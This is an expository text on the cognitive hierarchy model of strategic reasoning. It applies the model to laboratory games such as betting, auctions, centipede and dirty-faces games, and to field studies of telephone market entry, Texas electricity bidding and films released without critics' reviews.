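The CH model was designed for games in which players choose simultaneously and know all the payoffs. But a bidder at an auction knows things that her rivals don't, and a firm may see a rival's output before it sets its own. Camerer and colleagues suggested a simple extension in which step-zero players choose at random at every point where they might have to act, whatever they know. Everyone else best-responds at each of those points, working backwards from the end of the game. Because step-zero players might make any move, the other players can always form a belief about how a move came about.

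### A bet that nobody should accept

In 1982 Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that risk-averse people should not bet against each other based on private information if everyone is rational, knows that the others are rational, and so on. Camerer and colleagues tested the CH model on a betting game in which reaching this result takes four steps of reasoning. One of four equally likely states occurs, and the table shows how much player I wins from player II in each state.

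| State | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player I wins | 32 | −28 | 20 | −16 |

Player I learns only whether the state is one of A and B or one of C and D. Player II learns the exact state if it is A or D, and otherwise learns only that it is B or C. The bet counts only if both players accept.

Player II refuses to bet in A, where he is sure to lose. Player I, told "A or B", therefore cannot win and should refuse. Player II, told "B or C", should then refuse too, because player I would accept only in C, where he loses. Player I, told "C or D", should also refuse, because player II would accept only in D, where she loses. In equilibrium, no bet ever takes place.

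The CH model breaks this chain at different links for different players. The next table applies its formulas at τ = 1.5.

| Steps | Share of players | Player I, "A or B" | Player I, "C or D" | Player II, "B or C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | half bet | half bet | half bet |
| 1 | 33% | bet | bet | bet |
| 2 | 25% | refuse | bet | bet |
| 3 | 13% | refuse | bet | refuse |
| 4 or more | 7% | refuse | nearly all bet | refuse |
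| **Total betting, CH formulas** | | **45%** | **88%** | **70%** |
| **Total betting, as published** | | **46%** | **89%** | **72%** |
| **Total betting, observed** | | **77%** | **53%** | **83%** |

A step-1 player I expects her opponent to accept the bet half the time in any state. She bets because she would win 32 in A and lose only 28 in B. A step-2 player I realises that step-1 opponents refuse in A, so she expects 20% acceptance there and 80% in B. This makes the bet worth 0.2 × 32 − 0.8 × 28, or −16.

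The observed rates come from the first round of an experiment by Ylva Sovik. People did bet, as the model predicts and equilibrium doesn't, but the model gets the pattern across the three cases wrong. It predicts that player I will bet about twice as often on "C or D" as on "A or B", but the real players bet more often on "A or B". The model's typical error is 28 percentage points. If it assumed that everyone above step 0 stopped at step 1, it would predict a rate of 89% in all three cases and its typical error would be 22 points, so the higher steps of reasoning make the forecast worse here.

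Camerer and colleagues also proposed a test in which the stake in state C rises from 20 to 32. They expect betting to fall to 46% on "C or D" and 12% on "B or C". The formulas give 46% for the first but about 30% for the second, because step-3 opponents would infer that player I now bets more readily in B than in C and would start to accept.

### Auctions and the winner's curse

A step-1 player sees no connection between what other people know and what they do. Lin (2022), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, points out that this makes her fully "cursed", a term economists borrowed from the winner's curse in auctions. When several firms bid for an oil field of uncertain size, the winner is usually the one with the most optimistic estimate, and a bidder who forgets this pays too much. Moviegoers make a similar mistake if they infer nothing about a film's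 quality from a studio's decision to keep it from critics.

Crawford and Iriberri applied the level-k model to the winner's curse in *Level-k Auctions* (2007). Their level-1 bidder thinks that rival bids carry no information, so she doesn't lower her own bid to allow for the chance that she wins because she overestimated the prize. The model can also produce overbidding in some auctions where each bidder knows what the prize is worth to her, which cursedness alone can't do.

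In a 2010 experiment, Asen Ivanov, Dan Levin and Muriel Niederle tested whether beliefs cause overbidding. Two bidders each receive a private number, and the prize is worth the larger of the two. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. The prize is never worth less than your own number, so you have no reason to bid below it. If your rival also never bids below their number, any price above yours is at least the value of the prize, so you have no reason to bid above your number either. In equilibrium both players bid their own numbers.

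If the numbers run from 0 to 10, a level-1 bidder expects the average of the larger number, and bids that.

| Own number | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium bid | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Level-1 bid | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 10 |

After a first set of auctions, Ivanov and colleagues had people bid against a computer that repeated their own earlier bids, so beliefs about strangers no longer mattered. Anyone who had overbid now faced an overbidding opponent, and bidding above one's own number can't make money against such an opponent. But most overbidders kept overbidding, and the researchers concluded that theories of mistaken beliefs can't explain the winner's curse.

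Miguel Costa-Gomes and Makoto Shimoji replied that the analysis of the experiment had misapplied the theories it rejected. In 2016, Colin Camerer, Salvatore Nunnari and Thomas Palfrey ran a new experiment on the same kind of auction. People overbid when their number was low and bid close to it when it was high. A model of noisy choice reproduced this fairly well, and adding either cursed or hierarchical beliefs improved the fit. They found the same pattern in the 2010 data.

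Noise is plausible here because many overbids don't reduce the bidder's expected payoff. Against a level-1 rival, who never bids below 5, a bidder holding a 0 can bid 4 with no risk of winning, so her failure to correct that bid is weak evidence about her beliefs. But this reply defends only a version of the CH model in which people respond noisily, and it leaves the version with exact best responses refuted.

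### The centipede game

In a six-stage centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot.

| Game ends at stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Nobody takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mover gets | **10** | 8 | **26** | 24 | **42** | 40 | 58 |
| Second mover gets | 0 | **18** | 16 | **34** | 32 | **50** | 48 |

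The bold figure belongs to the player who takes. At stage 6 the second mover does better with 50 than with 48, so he should take. Knowing this, the first mover should take 42 at stage 5 instead of ending up with 40. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, back to stage 1, where she takes 10 and leaves him nothing. Game theorists call this backward induction. Both players could have had at least 32 by waiting until stage 5.

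Few people play the equilibrium of the centipede game, which is to take at the first opportunity. In the first experiment on the game, run by McKelvey and Palfrey in 1992, only about 6% of players did so. Results for chess grandmasters conflict. One team reported that every grandmaster it tested took at the first opportunity, and another that none of its 16 did.

Limited reasoning explains the delay because passing risks a small loss for a much larger gain. A player who passes loses 2 points if the other player takes next and gains 16 if he passes too. She should therefore take only if she thinks the chance that he will pass is below 2/18, or 11%. A step-1 player thinks the chance is 50%, so she keeps passing unless she is the second mover at the last stage.

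Other theories also predict delay. Some players may pass because they are generous or care about the total payoff, and noisy players pass by mistake. *Non-equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík, 2020) used many versions of the game to separate these explanations. No single model explained the variety of behaviour, but level-k thinking and quantal response equilibrium together explained most of the non-equilibrium choices.

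### Learning about the other player's steps

When people move in turn, each move reveals something about how the mover thinks. The level-k model handles this information poorly. A level-2 player is certain that her partner is level 1, so if he makes a move that no level-1 player would make, the model doesn't specify what she then believes. Lin and Palfrey (2024), in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, instead start from CH beliefs and let players update them by Bayes' rule. People who see others choose before them, such as investors, draw similar inferences.

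In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) estimated τ = 1.25 from a pilot study. With that value in the game above, a step-2 first mover initially puts the chance that her partner is a step-zero player at 44%. A step-zero partner passes on both of his first two turns only a quarter of the time, whereas a step-1 partner always does. By stage 5, after two passes, her estimate has dropped to 17%. Only a step-zero partner would pass again, and only half the time, so she puts the chance of another pass at 8%. That is below the 11% needed to make passing worthwhile, so she takes.

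The reasoning goes no further back than that. At stage 4, a second mover knows that step-1 first movers will pass at stage 5, so he expects at least an even chance of a pass, however many steps of reasoning he does. He therefore passes too. The reasoning unravels to the first stage only if τ is much higher.

Updating can also lead sophisticated players away from backward induction. If a player makes a move that is worse than some other move whatever happens next, everyone above step zero concludes that this player is choosing at random and plays accordingly from then on. This holds no matter how rare step-zero players are.

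### The same game in two forms

Experimenters often have people play a centipede game by writing down a plan, "stop at my first turn", "at my second", "at my third" or "never", and then match the plans. This yields more data because it shows what people would do at stages that play seldom reaches. Equilibrium theory treats this procedure and turn-by-turn play as the same game.

The CH model predicts different play in the two versions because step-zero players behave differently in them. A step-zero player who flips a coin at each turn passes all three times with probability 1/8, while one who picks one of four plans at random chooses "never" with probability 1/4. When players choose plans, the step-2 first mover therefore puts the chance of a pass at stage 6 at 14% instead of 8%, and plans never to take. Only first movers at step 3 or higher plan to take at stage 5. The table gives the predictions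 for the whole population at τ = 1.25.

| Game ends at | Stages 1–4 | Stage 5 | Stage 6 | Nobody takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players move in turn | 38% | 31% | 30% | 1% |
| Players submit plans | 27% | 17% | 51% | 5% |

Lin and Palfrey proved that in a broad class of centipede games, play ends earlier when players take turns than when they choose plans in advance. This holds for any distribution of steps, so changing τ can't reverse the effect. In *Reduced Strategies and Cognitive Hierarchies in the Extensive and Normal Form*, Battigalli (2023) showed that the whole difference comes from how step-zero players randomise. If people have to fill in a decision for each of their three turns, including turns that their own earlier choice rules out, they have eight plans instead of four. Choosing among the eight at random is equivalent to flipping a coin at each turn, so the difference disappears.

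Lin and Palfrey checked the prediction against an earlier experiment by García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík, in which 151 people submitted plans for centipede games and 352 others played one game in turn. In the three games where the model predicts a difference between the two formats, play in turn ended earlier, though only marginally in one of them. In a fourth game, where the model's prediction is ambiguous, play in turn ended slightly later, but not significantly.

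Hu and colleagues then tested the model by having 192 students at two Californian universities play six games in all three forms. They chose payoffs so that the model predicted a large gap in three games and a small one in the other three. On average the games ended at stage 4.00 with four plans, 3.86 when played in turn and 3.86 with eight plans. The model predicts this order, and no significant difference between the four-plan form and the other two contradicted that prediction.

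The model did not predict the size of this effect well. The gap between choosing among four plans and playing in turn was 0.12 of a stage in the games chosen for a large effect and 0.17 in those chosen for a small one. For the game in the table, one of the three "large" ones, the formulas imply a gap of about 0.7 of a stage.

Noise again improves the fit greatly. The dynamic hierarchy with exact best responses has a log-likelihood of −4,270 and an estimated τ of 1.25, the same as in the pilot. A version of quantal response equilibrium for games played in turns, which also has one parameter, reaches −3,986. Combining the hierarchy with noisy responses gives −3,927 and raises τ to 4.03 because, as in the matrix games, the model no longer needs so many step-zero players to explain stray choices. When Hu and colleagues fitted the combined model to the pilot data, it also identified the games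 with the larger gaps more accurately, but they already knew the results by then.

### Reading a partner's silence

The dirty-faces game combines private information with moves in turn. Each of two players can see whether the other's face is dirty but not whether her own is. Both hear an announcement that at least one face is dirty. In each period, a player can either wait or claim that her own face is dirty. She gains if the claim is true and loses if it is false.

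A player who sees a clean face knows that hers is dirty. If she sees a dirty one, she has to wait to see whether her partner claims. If he doesn't claim in the first period, he can't have seen a clean face, so hers must be dirty, and in equilibrium she claims in the second.

That inference requires trust in the partner's reasoning. A step-1 player learns nothing from her partner's silence, because she thinks he acts at random. Suppose a step-2 player at τ = 1.5 starts with even odds that her face is dirty. Her partner would stay silent 80% of the time if her face is dirty, since step-1 partners and half of step-0 partners would wait, and 20% of the time if it is clean. After one silence she is 80% sure her face is dirty, and after a second she is 88% sure. A step-3 player is 86% sure after the first silence. Players who take more steps therefore claim earlier, whereas in equilibrium everyone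 claims in the same period.

Lin fitted this model to an experiment by Ralph-Christopher Bayer and Mickey Chan, in which about half the subjects made fewer than two steps of reasoning. The model fitted significantly better than a CH model that treats the game as a single choice among plans, and about as well as quantal response equilibrium. Lin (2024) later ran the dirty-faces game in two strategically equivalent forms, and behaviour differed between them as the dynamic hierarchy predicts.

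### Two firms choosing when to move

In an experiment by Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann, two firms each chose an output from 3 to 15 units, either in a first period or after waiting to see what the other had done. If both produce the simultaneous-move equilibrium of 8, each earns 64. If one firm commits to 12 in the first period, its rival's best response is 6, and the leader earns 72 to the rival's 36. The standard refinements of equilibrium predict one leader and one follower, but this outcome occurred in only 4% of markets in the first five rounds.

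Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, explain why few firms lead. A step-1 firm assumes its rival acts at random and can't be influenced, so it waits and responds. A step-2 firm that leads by committing to 10 units earns 70 instead of 64 against a step-1 rival, but about 50 instead of 59 against a random one. Committing is therefore worthwhile only if step-1 firms outnumber step-zero firms by enough, which requires a τ of about 1.58 or more. Committing to 12 units would be worthwhile only if τ were above 7.

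Carvalho and Santos-Pinto call values of τ, the average number of thinking steps, from 1.58 to 7 empirically reasonable. The recommended value of 1.5 is slightly below that range, and their own estimate for the first five rounds, 1.29, is also below it. When τ is 1.5, step-2 firms wait, and firms start committing to 10 only at step 3.

The CH model fitted to these data includes noisy responses and has two parameters, as does the comparison model, a mixture of equilibrium play and random choice. The CH model has a log-likelihood of −401 and the equilibrium mixture −423, compared with −519 for pure guessing and −337 for a perfect match to the observed frequencies. The CH model predicts that 56.5% of firms commit in the first period, against 56% observed and 77% predicted by the mixture. Participants saw the results of each round, so some of this behaviour may reflect learning. The CH model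 does worse on first-period commitments to 10 units, the choice its step-2 reasoning was meant to explain. These made up 13% of all choices, but the CH model predicts 6% and the mixture 14%.

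## Firms: technology adoption, market entry and electricity bids

In the laboratory, experimenters set the payoffs, so they can work out what each player should have done. Economists who study firms usually see only the decisions. They have to estimate from the same data how profitable each option was and how well managers predicted their rivals' decisions, so a mistake about one can lead to a wrong conclusion about the other.

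### Entry into local telephone markets

Before 1996, American cities had little competition in local telephone service. The Telecommunications Act of that year opened the market to new companies, and by 1998 many were entering, often in the same cities. Only 42% of the companies with a licence to enter mid-sized cities in 1998 survived as independent companies through 2002.

Goldfarb and Xiao (2011), in *Who Thinks about the Competition?*, studied which of 234 US cities with 100,000 to one million residents new local telephone companies entered. A new company needed a state licence, so they counted each state's licence holders as potential entrants. In 1998 the average city had 25 potential entrants and 2 actual ones.

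In a 2008 draft, Goldfarb and Xiao describe two companies at opposite extremes. NETtel, founded in 1996 and run by a young chief executive, spent $70 million on capital in 1999 alone, often in cities where it faced six or more other newcomers. It went bankrupt in late 2000. Sage Telecom, run by a former long-distance executive, looked for rural and suburban markets that no other newcomer had entered, and survived the shakeout.

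The model starts from an equation for the profit of company j in city m:

profit = β₀ + βX_m + ψN_m + ξ_m + ε_jm

X_m represents the city's characteristics, such as its population and number of businesses. N_m is the number of rival newcomers, and ψ is the effect of each rival on profit. ξ_m represents what the companies know about the city but the researchers don't, and ε_jm is a random term known only to the company itself. Companies choose at the same time, so each replaces N_m with the number of rivals it expects and enters if its expected profit is positive.

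In the original CH model, step-zero players would enter any market half the time. Goldfarb and Xiao thought companies were unlikely to overlook that larger cities have more customers, so their step-zero companies enter any city that would be profitable without rivals. Step-1 companies expect all their rivals to be step-zero, so they avoid the attractive cities. Step-2 companies expect a mixture of step-zero and step-1 rivals, and so on.

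Each company also has its own τ:

τ_j = exp(γ₀ + γZ_j)

Z_j contains the chief executive's experience and education and the company's age and ownership. In each city, the company draws a new number of steps from a Poisson distribution with that τ. Its rivals know its τ but not the number it has drawn.

Entry games usually have several equilibria that differ in which companies enter. The cognitive hierarchy model gives a single prediction, which makes it easier to connect entry decisions with particular managers.

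### What the estimates say about managers

The mean τ for 1998 is 2.59, and individual companies range from 1.96 to 3.41. At the mean, 7.5% of companies ignore their rivals and 19% take one step of reasoning. Goldfarb and Xiao expected a higher τ than in the laboratory because entering a market is a more important decision than those in experiments. But their estimate is only roughly comparable with Camerer and colleagues' 1.5, because even a step-zero company here has studied the market, whereas a step-zero player in the laboratory has studied nothing.

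Goldfarb and Xiao report that, among managers without a degree in economics or business, τ is 26% higher for those with five years' experience than for those with one. (They read the coefficient directly as a percentage, but their exponential formula gives 30%.) For the 73% of managers who have such a degree, the estimated effect of experience is almost exactly zero. The degree raises τ by about 40% for a manager with little experience, so education and experience seem to be substitutes. Older companies have a higher τ, while subsidiaries and privately owned companies have a lower one.

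Some of the finer results are fragile. The 2008 draft found that graduate degrees went with a higher τ and the quality of the manager's university did not. The later version found that university quality went with a higher τ and graduate degrees did not.

Companies with a higher estimated τ in 1998 were more likely to survive until 2002, and among the survivors, those with a higher τ had higher revenue. The link with survival is significant only at the 90% level in the main specification. The link with revenue is based on 48 companies and is no longer significant once Goldfarb and Xiao control for the company's age and number of employees.

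When they fitted the model to the 2002 data, the mean τ rose to 4.35. They interpret this as a sign that the industry was moving towards equilibrium after the 2001 shakeout. By then, though, companies could see which cities their rivals had entered, so a model of simultaneous choice fits their decisions less well. The managers' backgrounds also no longer predicted τ well.

### One entry rate, two explanations

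A city may attract few companies because rivals hurt profits badly, or because managers are good at predicting that many others will enter. Data on average entry can't distinguish these explanations. The next table applies the model's formulas to a city with 25 potential entrants, all with the same τ, where a company without rivals would be as likely to lose money as to make it. The first case combines unsophisticated managers with strong competition, using the 1998 estimate of ψ. The second combines sophisticated managers with weak competition, using the 2002 estimates of both τ and ψ.

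| Steps | Share, τ = 1 | Chance of entering, ψ = −0.655 | Share, τ = 4.35 | Chance of entering, ψ = −0.205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 37% | 0% | 6% | 1% |
| 2 | 18% | 0% | 12% | 31% |
| 3 | 6% | 0% | 18% | 12% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 0% | 63% | 18% |
| **All companies** | | **18%** | | **18%** |

Goldfarb and Xiao distinguish a low τ from a high τ by how much companies differ in their chance of entering. Some companies enter readily and others hardly ever do when τ is low, while most have a similar chance when τ is high.

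This argument is incomplete because the data record only whether a company entered, and each company draws a new number of steps in every city. Two companies with the same τ therefore have the same 18% chance before the draw, in either case, and their entry records would look alike. The estimation can use differences between companies with different managers and changes in entry from city to city. In a version where all companies share one τ, it can use only the changes between cities, and the estimate of 2.90 depends heavily on the assumed formulas being right.

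By 2002, the estimate of τ had risen from 2.59 to 4.35, and the estimated effect of a rival on profits had shrunk from −0.655 to −0.205. Managers may have become better at predicting one another, or rivals may have reduced profits less, and estimating the model requires dividing the change between these two causes.

Average entry is also weak evidence of whether companies were in equilibrium. With the 1998 estimates, 8.7% of potential entrants would enter the city in the table, the same share as in the Nash equilibrium where all companies behave alike and ψ is the same. The CH model and equilibrium also make similar predictions in the laboratory entry game. Goldfarb and Xiao acknowledge that they can't run a nested test, which would compare their model with a version of itself restricted to equilibrium.

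### Results that don't need the hierarchy

Some of the findings would hold even if managers didn't reason in steps. Before fitting the CH model, Goldfarb and Xiao ran ordinary regressions of entry on the managers' backgrounds and the number of competitors. Companies are more likely to enter cities with more competitors, because attractive cities attract many firms. But each extra competitor is associated with a 3.6 percentage point higher chance of entry when the manager has one year's experience, and only 1.5 points when the manager has twenty. The association was also weaker for graduates of selective universities and managers with economics or business degrees.

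The link with survival would also stand. The estimated τ is calculated from characteristics of the company and its manager, so the result means only that companies with those characteristics lasted longer. Separate regressions without the CH model show that experience and education were associated with survival.

The estimates of τ, their rise by 2002, and the interpretation of τ as skill in predicting rivals all depend on the model's structure. That interpretation assumes that a manager's background affects profit only through her forecast of the competition. In support of this assumption, Goldfarb and Xiao show that among the 472 actual entries, companies with experienced or well-educated managers were no more likely to survive than others. They infer that these managers are better at choosing markets, not at running the business afterwards.

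The same pattern could arise without deeper reasoning if experienced managers had inside information about where rivals were going. Companies that hire such managers may also differ in other ways, such as the quality of the rest of their staff.

### Adopting faster modems

The telephone study grew out of earlier work on internet service providers. In the late 1990s, providers had to decide whether to offer 56K modems, which came in two incompatible versions. Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman (2005), in *Coordination vs. differentiation in a standards war*, found that providers were less likely to adopt the version that more of their competitors had adopted. A provider therefore had reason to forecast its rivals' choices.

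Goldfarb and Botao Yang fitted a similar CH model to these adoption decisions in 2009. As in the telephone study, step-zero providers acted as if competition were irrelevant. According to Goldfarb and Xiao's summary, providers with higher estimated ability were more likely to be in business ten years later, and in simulations, greater strategic ability slowed the spread of the technology. The slower spread makes sense if the modems are worth less to a provider when its rivals offer them too, since a provider that ignores rivals then overestimates the gain from adopting. Goldfarb and Yang had no data on managers or firm characteristics, so they could not check whether estimated ability was related to the people making the decisions.

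### Electricity bids with known costs

Economists usually study pricing by assuming that firms are in equilibrium and working backwards from prices to costs. If firms may have wrong beliefs, many combinations of costs and beliefs explain the same prices. Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, avoided this problem by studying Texas power producers, whose costs can be calculated from fuel prices and each generator's efficiency.

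Texas producers sell most of their power in advance. An hourly auction then settles the difference between scheduled production and actual demand, which is 2% to 5% of all power. Each firm submits a list of prices and the extra quantity it would supply at each. The operator finds the price at which total supply meets demand and pays everyone that price.

For a firm that best-responds, the offer at each price p satisfies

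p − c = (S − Q) / r

Here c is the cost of producing one more unit, S is the quantity the firm offers at that price, Q is the quantity it already owes under contracts, and r is the sales it would lose if the price rose by $1. r is larger when rivals offer more power as the price rises. Suppose a firm offers 100 megawatts beyond its contracts. If it expects to lose 20 megawatts of sales for each extra dollar, it should ask for $5 above cost. If it expects its rivals to react less, so that r is 10, it should ask for $10 above cost.

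Firms that underestimate their rivals' response therefore bid too high, and the operator passes over their plants. Most of the Texas firms did this. Only Reliant, the largest firm, earned more than half of what it could have gained from the auction. Depending on the firm, bidding optimally would have earned between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year more than offering nothing beyond its contracts.

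The operator published the combined bids two days after each auction, so firms could have used public information to bid more profitably. Hortaçsu and colleagues calculated what each firm would have earned by best-responding to its rivals' bids from three days before. Every firm except the largest would have earned more this way than it did with its actual bids.

### Firm size and the number of steps

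Hortaçsu and colleagues fitted the CH model to 12 firms in 99 auctions, held at 6 pm on weekdays between August 2002 and January 2003. They assumed that step-0 firms offer exactly the quantity they owe under contracts, whatever the price. Step-1 firms think all their rivals do this, so they expect little competition and ask high prices. Step-2 firms expect some rivals to offer more, so they ask lower prices. By the fourth or fifth step, the predicted bids hardly change from one step to the next.

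Hortaçsu and colleagues based this step-zero rule on the data, in which the firms that earned the smallest share of their potential profit bid in nearly this way. They also considered a rule under which step-zero firms bid their costs, but the bids of higher-step firms would then approach the best response from the other side and never be as high as the observed bids. The model therefore assumes that firms err by offering too little, and the estimates measure only how far each firm errs in that direction.

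In the main version, τ depends only on firm size. The smallest of the 12 firms, which is 11% as large as the largest, has about a 50% chance of being at step 0, 35% at step 1 and 10% at step 2. Only the largest firms bid close to what equilibrium predicts.

Size may matter because large firms can afford specialists. Hortaçsu and colleagues collected the education of the firms' traders from LinkedIn and other public sources. When they controlled for whether a firm had any trader with a degree in economics, business or finance, the coefficient on size fell from 14.6 to 3.1. This is suggestive at best, because there were only 12 firms and some guesswork about who was in charge. Their slides compare a trader at a large former utility, who had been trading energy in recent years, with one at a small municipal utility, who had spent most of his career operating the power system.

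Noisy choice is a poor explanation here, because the small Texas firms chose unprofitable strategies again and again.

### The nuclear outage

In October 2002 a large nuclear generator shut down for about two months, which removed some 2,300 megawatts from the market. Every firm could see that there was less spare cheap power, so each should have expected weaker competition and raised its asking prices for extra power.

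The three largest firms offered on average 73 more megawatts for each extra dollar in the price before the outage, but only 26 during it. After adjusting for changes in their own costs and differences between the firms, the drop is 19 megawatts. The three smallest firms offered about 1.3 megawatts per extra dollar both before and during the outage. They responded to changes in their own costs, as one would expect of firms that pay attention to their own plants and ignore their rivals. But they offered so little power to begin with that they had little room to cut back.

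That comparison doesn't depend on the CH model. Hortaçsu and colleagues also tested the model by estimating it on the other auctions and forecasting profits during the outage. The table shows how much of the variation in actual profits each theory explains.

| | CH model | Best response to rivals' actual bids |
|---|---|---|
| All auctions | 67% | 49% |
| Outage auctions, CH model estimated on the others | 56% | 25% |

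The second column, a proxy for equilibrium, has no fitted parameters, whereas the CH model has two, plus a step-zero rule chosen after looking at bids. The held-out forecast removes some of that advantage. But it covers the same 12 firms, so it shows that their habits were stable and doesn't test whether the link between size and τ holds in another market.

### What better bidding would save

When small firms bid too high, their low-cost plants sit idle and more expensive plants run instead. Hortaçsu and colleagues used the fitted model to simulate two remedies. The first raises the τ of some firms, as hiring better traders might. The second merges two firms' bidding operations and gives both firms the τ of the larger one. The table shows the change in production costs.

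| Change | Auctions for extra power | Auctions to cut production |
|---|---|---|
| Six smallest firms reach the median firm's τ | −7.0% | −18.4% |
| Firms above the median reach the largest firm's τ | −2.7% | −13.4% |
| Smallest and largest firms merge | −2.6% | −6.5% |
| Median and largest firms merge | +10.3% | +10.4% |
| Two largest firms merge | +18.4% | +48.7% |

The paper's introduction gives the gain from the first change as 9% to 16%, a narrower range than its own table supports.

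Raising the strategic level of the small firms helps most because, although they own little capacity, they hold back so much of it. In the auctions for extra power, 6.2 of the 7.0 points gained come from their own bids. The rest comes from rivals who notice the change and lower their prices too.

Mergers have two opposing effects. The larger firm's traders make better use of the smaller firm's plants, but the merged firm has more power to raise prices. The first effect is stronger only when one of the firms is small. This is the study's most practical result because regulators normally worry only about the second effect. The predicted benefit of mergers involving small firms follows from Hortaçsu and colleagues' direct observation that low-cost plants went unused. The percentages depend on the CH model and on the assumption that a merger changes only the bidding in this auction.

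### Why didn't the firms learn?

The CH model was built for one-shot games. The Texas firms, however, had already bid in 8,760 hourly auctions before the period studied, and could look up their rivals' combined bids. A step-1 firm in the model still believes that its rivals offer nothing beyond their contracts.

The economist Ariel Pakes made this point in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (2017), slides discussing a draft of the study. He notes that learning models may end in equilibrium, whereas the CH model has firms making the same mistakes indefinitely, so one has to explain why they neither fail nor get bought. He also doubts the model's assumption that no firm believes a rival is more sophisticated than itself, since small firms may well know that large ones hire experts and run simulations.

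Hortaçsu and colleagues checked for learning by letting τ change over time. It rose so slowly that the distribution of steps was practically the same in the last week as in the first. Only one of the firms changed owners by 2005. Mistakes can evidently persist in this market, but that doesn't show that they are caused by wrong beliefs of the kind in the CH model.

Their interviews with some of the firms in 2004 point to a simpler cause. Large firms had trading floors, several employees with doctorates and their own software for computing bids. At the smaller firms, a few people who knew more about running the plant than about trading handled the bids when they had time. They didn't seem to consider how rivals would respond. A small firm that offers nothing beyond its contracts may never have formed a belief about its rivals. Hortaçsu and colleagues describe the CH model as an "as-if" account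 of management practices.

On that reading, τ measures how much effort a firm puts into the auction. This fits Alaoui and Penta's cost-benefit idea that people think further when more is at stake, and it would explain why size predicts τ so well. It also suggests that a firm's τ in this auction is a poor guide to how it would behave in a market that mattered more to it.

### Ordering scarce goods

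Laboratory experiments on business decisions are less realistic than field studies, but their payoffs are known. In *Cognitive Hierarchy in Capacity Allocation Games*, Cui and Zhang (2018) studied retailers who order from a supplier with limited capacity. If total orders exceed capacity, each retailer receives a share proportional to its order, so retailers have a reason to order more than they need.

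Suppose two retailers can each sell 60 units and the supplier has 100. If both order 60, each gets 50. A retailer who expects the other to order 60 can get her full 60 by ordering 90. If she expects the other to order 90, she needs to order 135, and each further step raises the order by 50%. But if she orders 135 and the other orders only 60, she receives 69 units and can't sell 9 of them.

The model of Cui and Zhang predicts larger orders when there are fewer retailers, when capacity is smaller and when the retailers are more sophisticated. It also predicts that a retailer's profit first rises and then falls as it takes more steps of reasoning. Their experiment, with money at stake, confirmed all of these predictions. The last result is a problem for the studies of telephone companies and internet providers, which treat more steps of reasoning as greater ability, because the company that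 reasons furthest doesn't always earn the most.

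## Moviegoers and lottery players

Consumers make strategic choices too, often with less experience than a firm and less at stake. A moviegoer has to interpret a film's lack of reviews, and a lottery player may have to guess which numbers other people will avoid. Economists have fitted the CH model to both kinds of choice. In both cases the data cover many decisions over time, so people had a chance to learn, but the CH model is a theory of first-time play and leaves out learning.

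### Why withholding a film should not pay

Studios usually show a film to critics before its release, but when they expect bad reviews they sometimes don't, and the film opens without any. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo measured how such films do at the box office in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012) and fitted the CH model to the same films in a companion paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013).

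In equilibrium, studios can't gain by withholding bad films from critics. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and studios know how good their films are. If they withhold every film below 50, the withheld films average 25. Moviegoers who understand this expect 25 from a film without reviews, so a studio with a film of 40 should show it to critics. Studios then withhold only films below 25, moviegoers expect 12.5, and the process repeats until only the worst film is withheld. Economists call this unravelling. It can stop early if disclosure is expensive, but a screening for critics costs only thousands of dollars, while the typical film costs tens of millions.

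In the CH version, step-0 moviegoers infer nothing from missing reviews and assume average quality, 50. Step-1 moviegoers think studios face step-0 moviegoers and so withhold every film below 50, which makes the average quality of withheld films 25. Step-2 moviegoers expect a mixture of these two types. At τ = 1.638, the value that Brown and colleagues estimated for 2000–2005, 38% of the people below step 2 are at step 0 and 62% are at step 1. Their average expectation is 34.5, so a step-2 moviegoer thinks studios withhold films below 34.5 and infers an average quality of half that, 17.2.

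The last column of the table gives the predicted audience for *When a Stranger Calls* as a share of the largest possible audience. The film was withheld from critics, who later ranked it in the bottom 7%.

| Steps | Share of moviegoers | Inferred quality, CH | Inferred quality, level-k | Predicted audience, CH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 50 | 50 | 0.54% |
| 1 | 32% | 25 | 25 | 0.47% |
| 2 | 26% | 17.2 | 12.5 | 0.45% |
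| 3 | 14% | 14.3 | 6.3 | 0.44% |
| 4 | 6% | 13.2 | 3.1 | 0.44% |
| 5 or more | 3% | about 12.7 | below 2 | 0.44% |

With level-k beliefs, the quality moviegoers infer halves at every step and approaches zero, as in equilibrium. With CH beliefs, it levels off at 12.7, because even the most sophisticated moviegoers know that many others are easily fooled. Under these beliefs, moviegoers as a whole expect an average quality of 25.3. Withheld films in 2000–2005 averaged 13.5, so moviegoers at step 3 and above would have been about right.

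Step-zero moviegoers in this version do not choose at random. If they did, half of them would go to each film, which would produce far too much revenue. Brown and colleagues admit that inventing a special rule for each game is not ideal.

### The premium for withheld films

Brown and colleagues' data cover 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios withheld 163 of them from critics before release. They regressed opening-weekend revenue on whether the studio had withheld the film, along with its quality, budget, advertising, number of cinemas, stars and genre. If moviegoers saw through the tactic, withheld films would earn no more than reviewed films of the same quality.

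In 2006–2009 withheld films earned about 35% more (a difference of 0.301 in log revenue). In 2000–2005 they earned about 6% more (0.059), but the standard error was 0.084, so the true premium could easily have been zero. The share of films withheld rose from 6% in 2000–2005 to 18% in 2006–2009.

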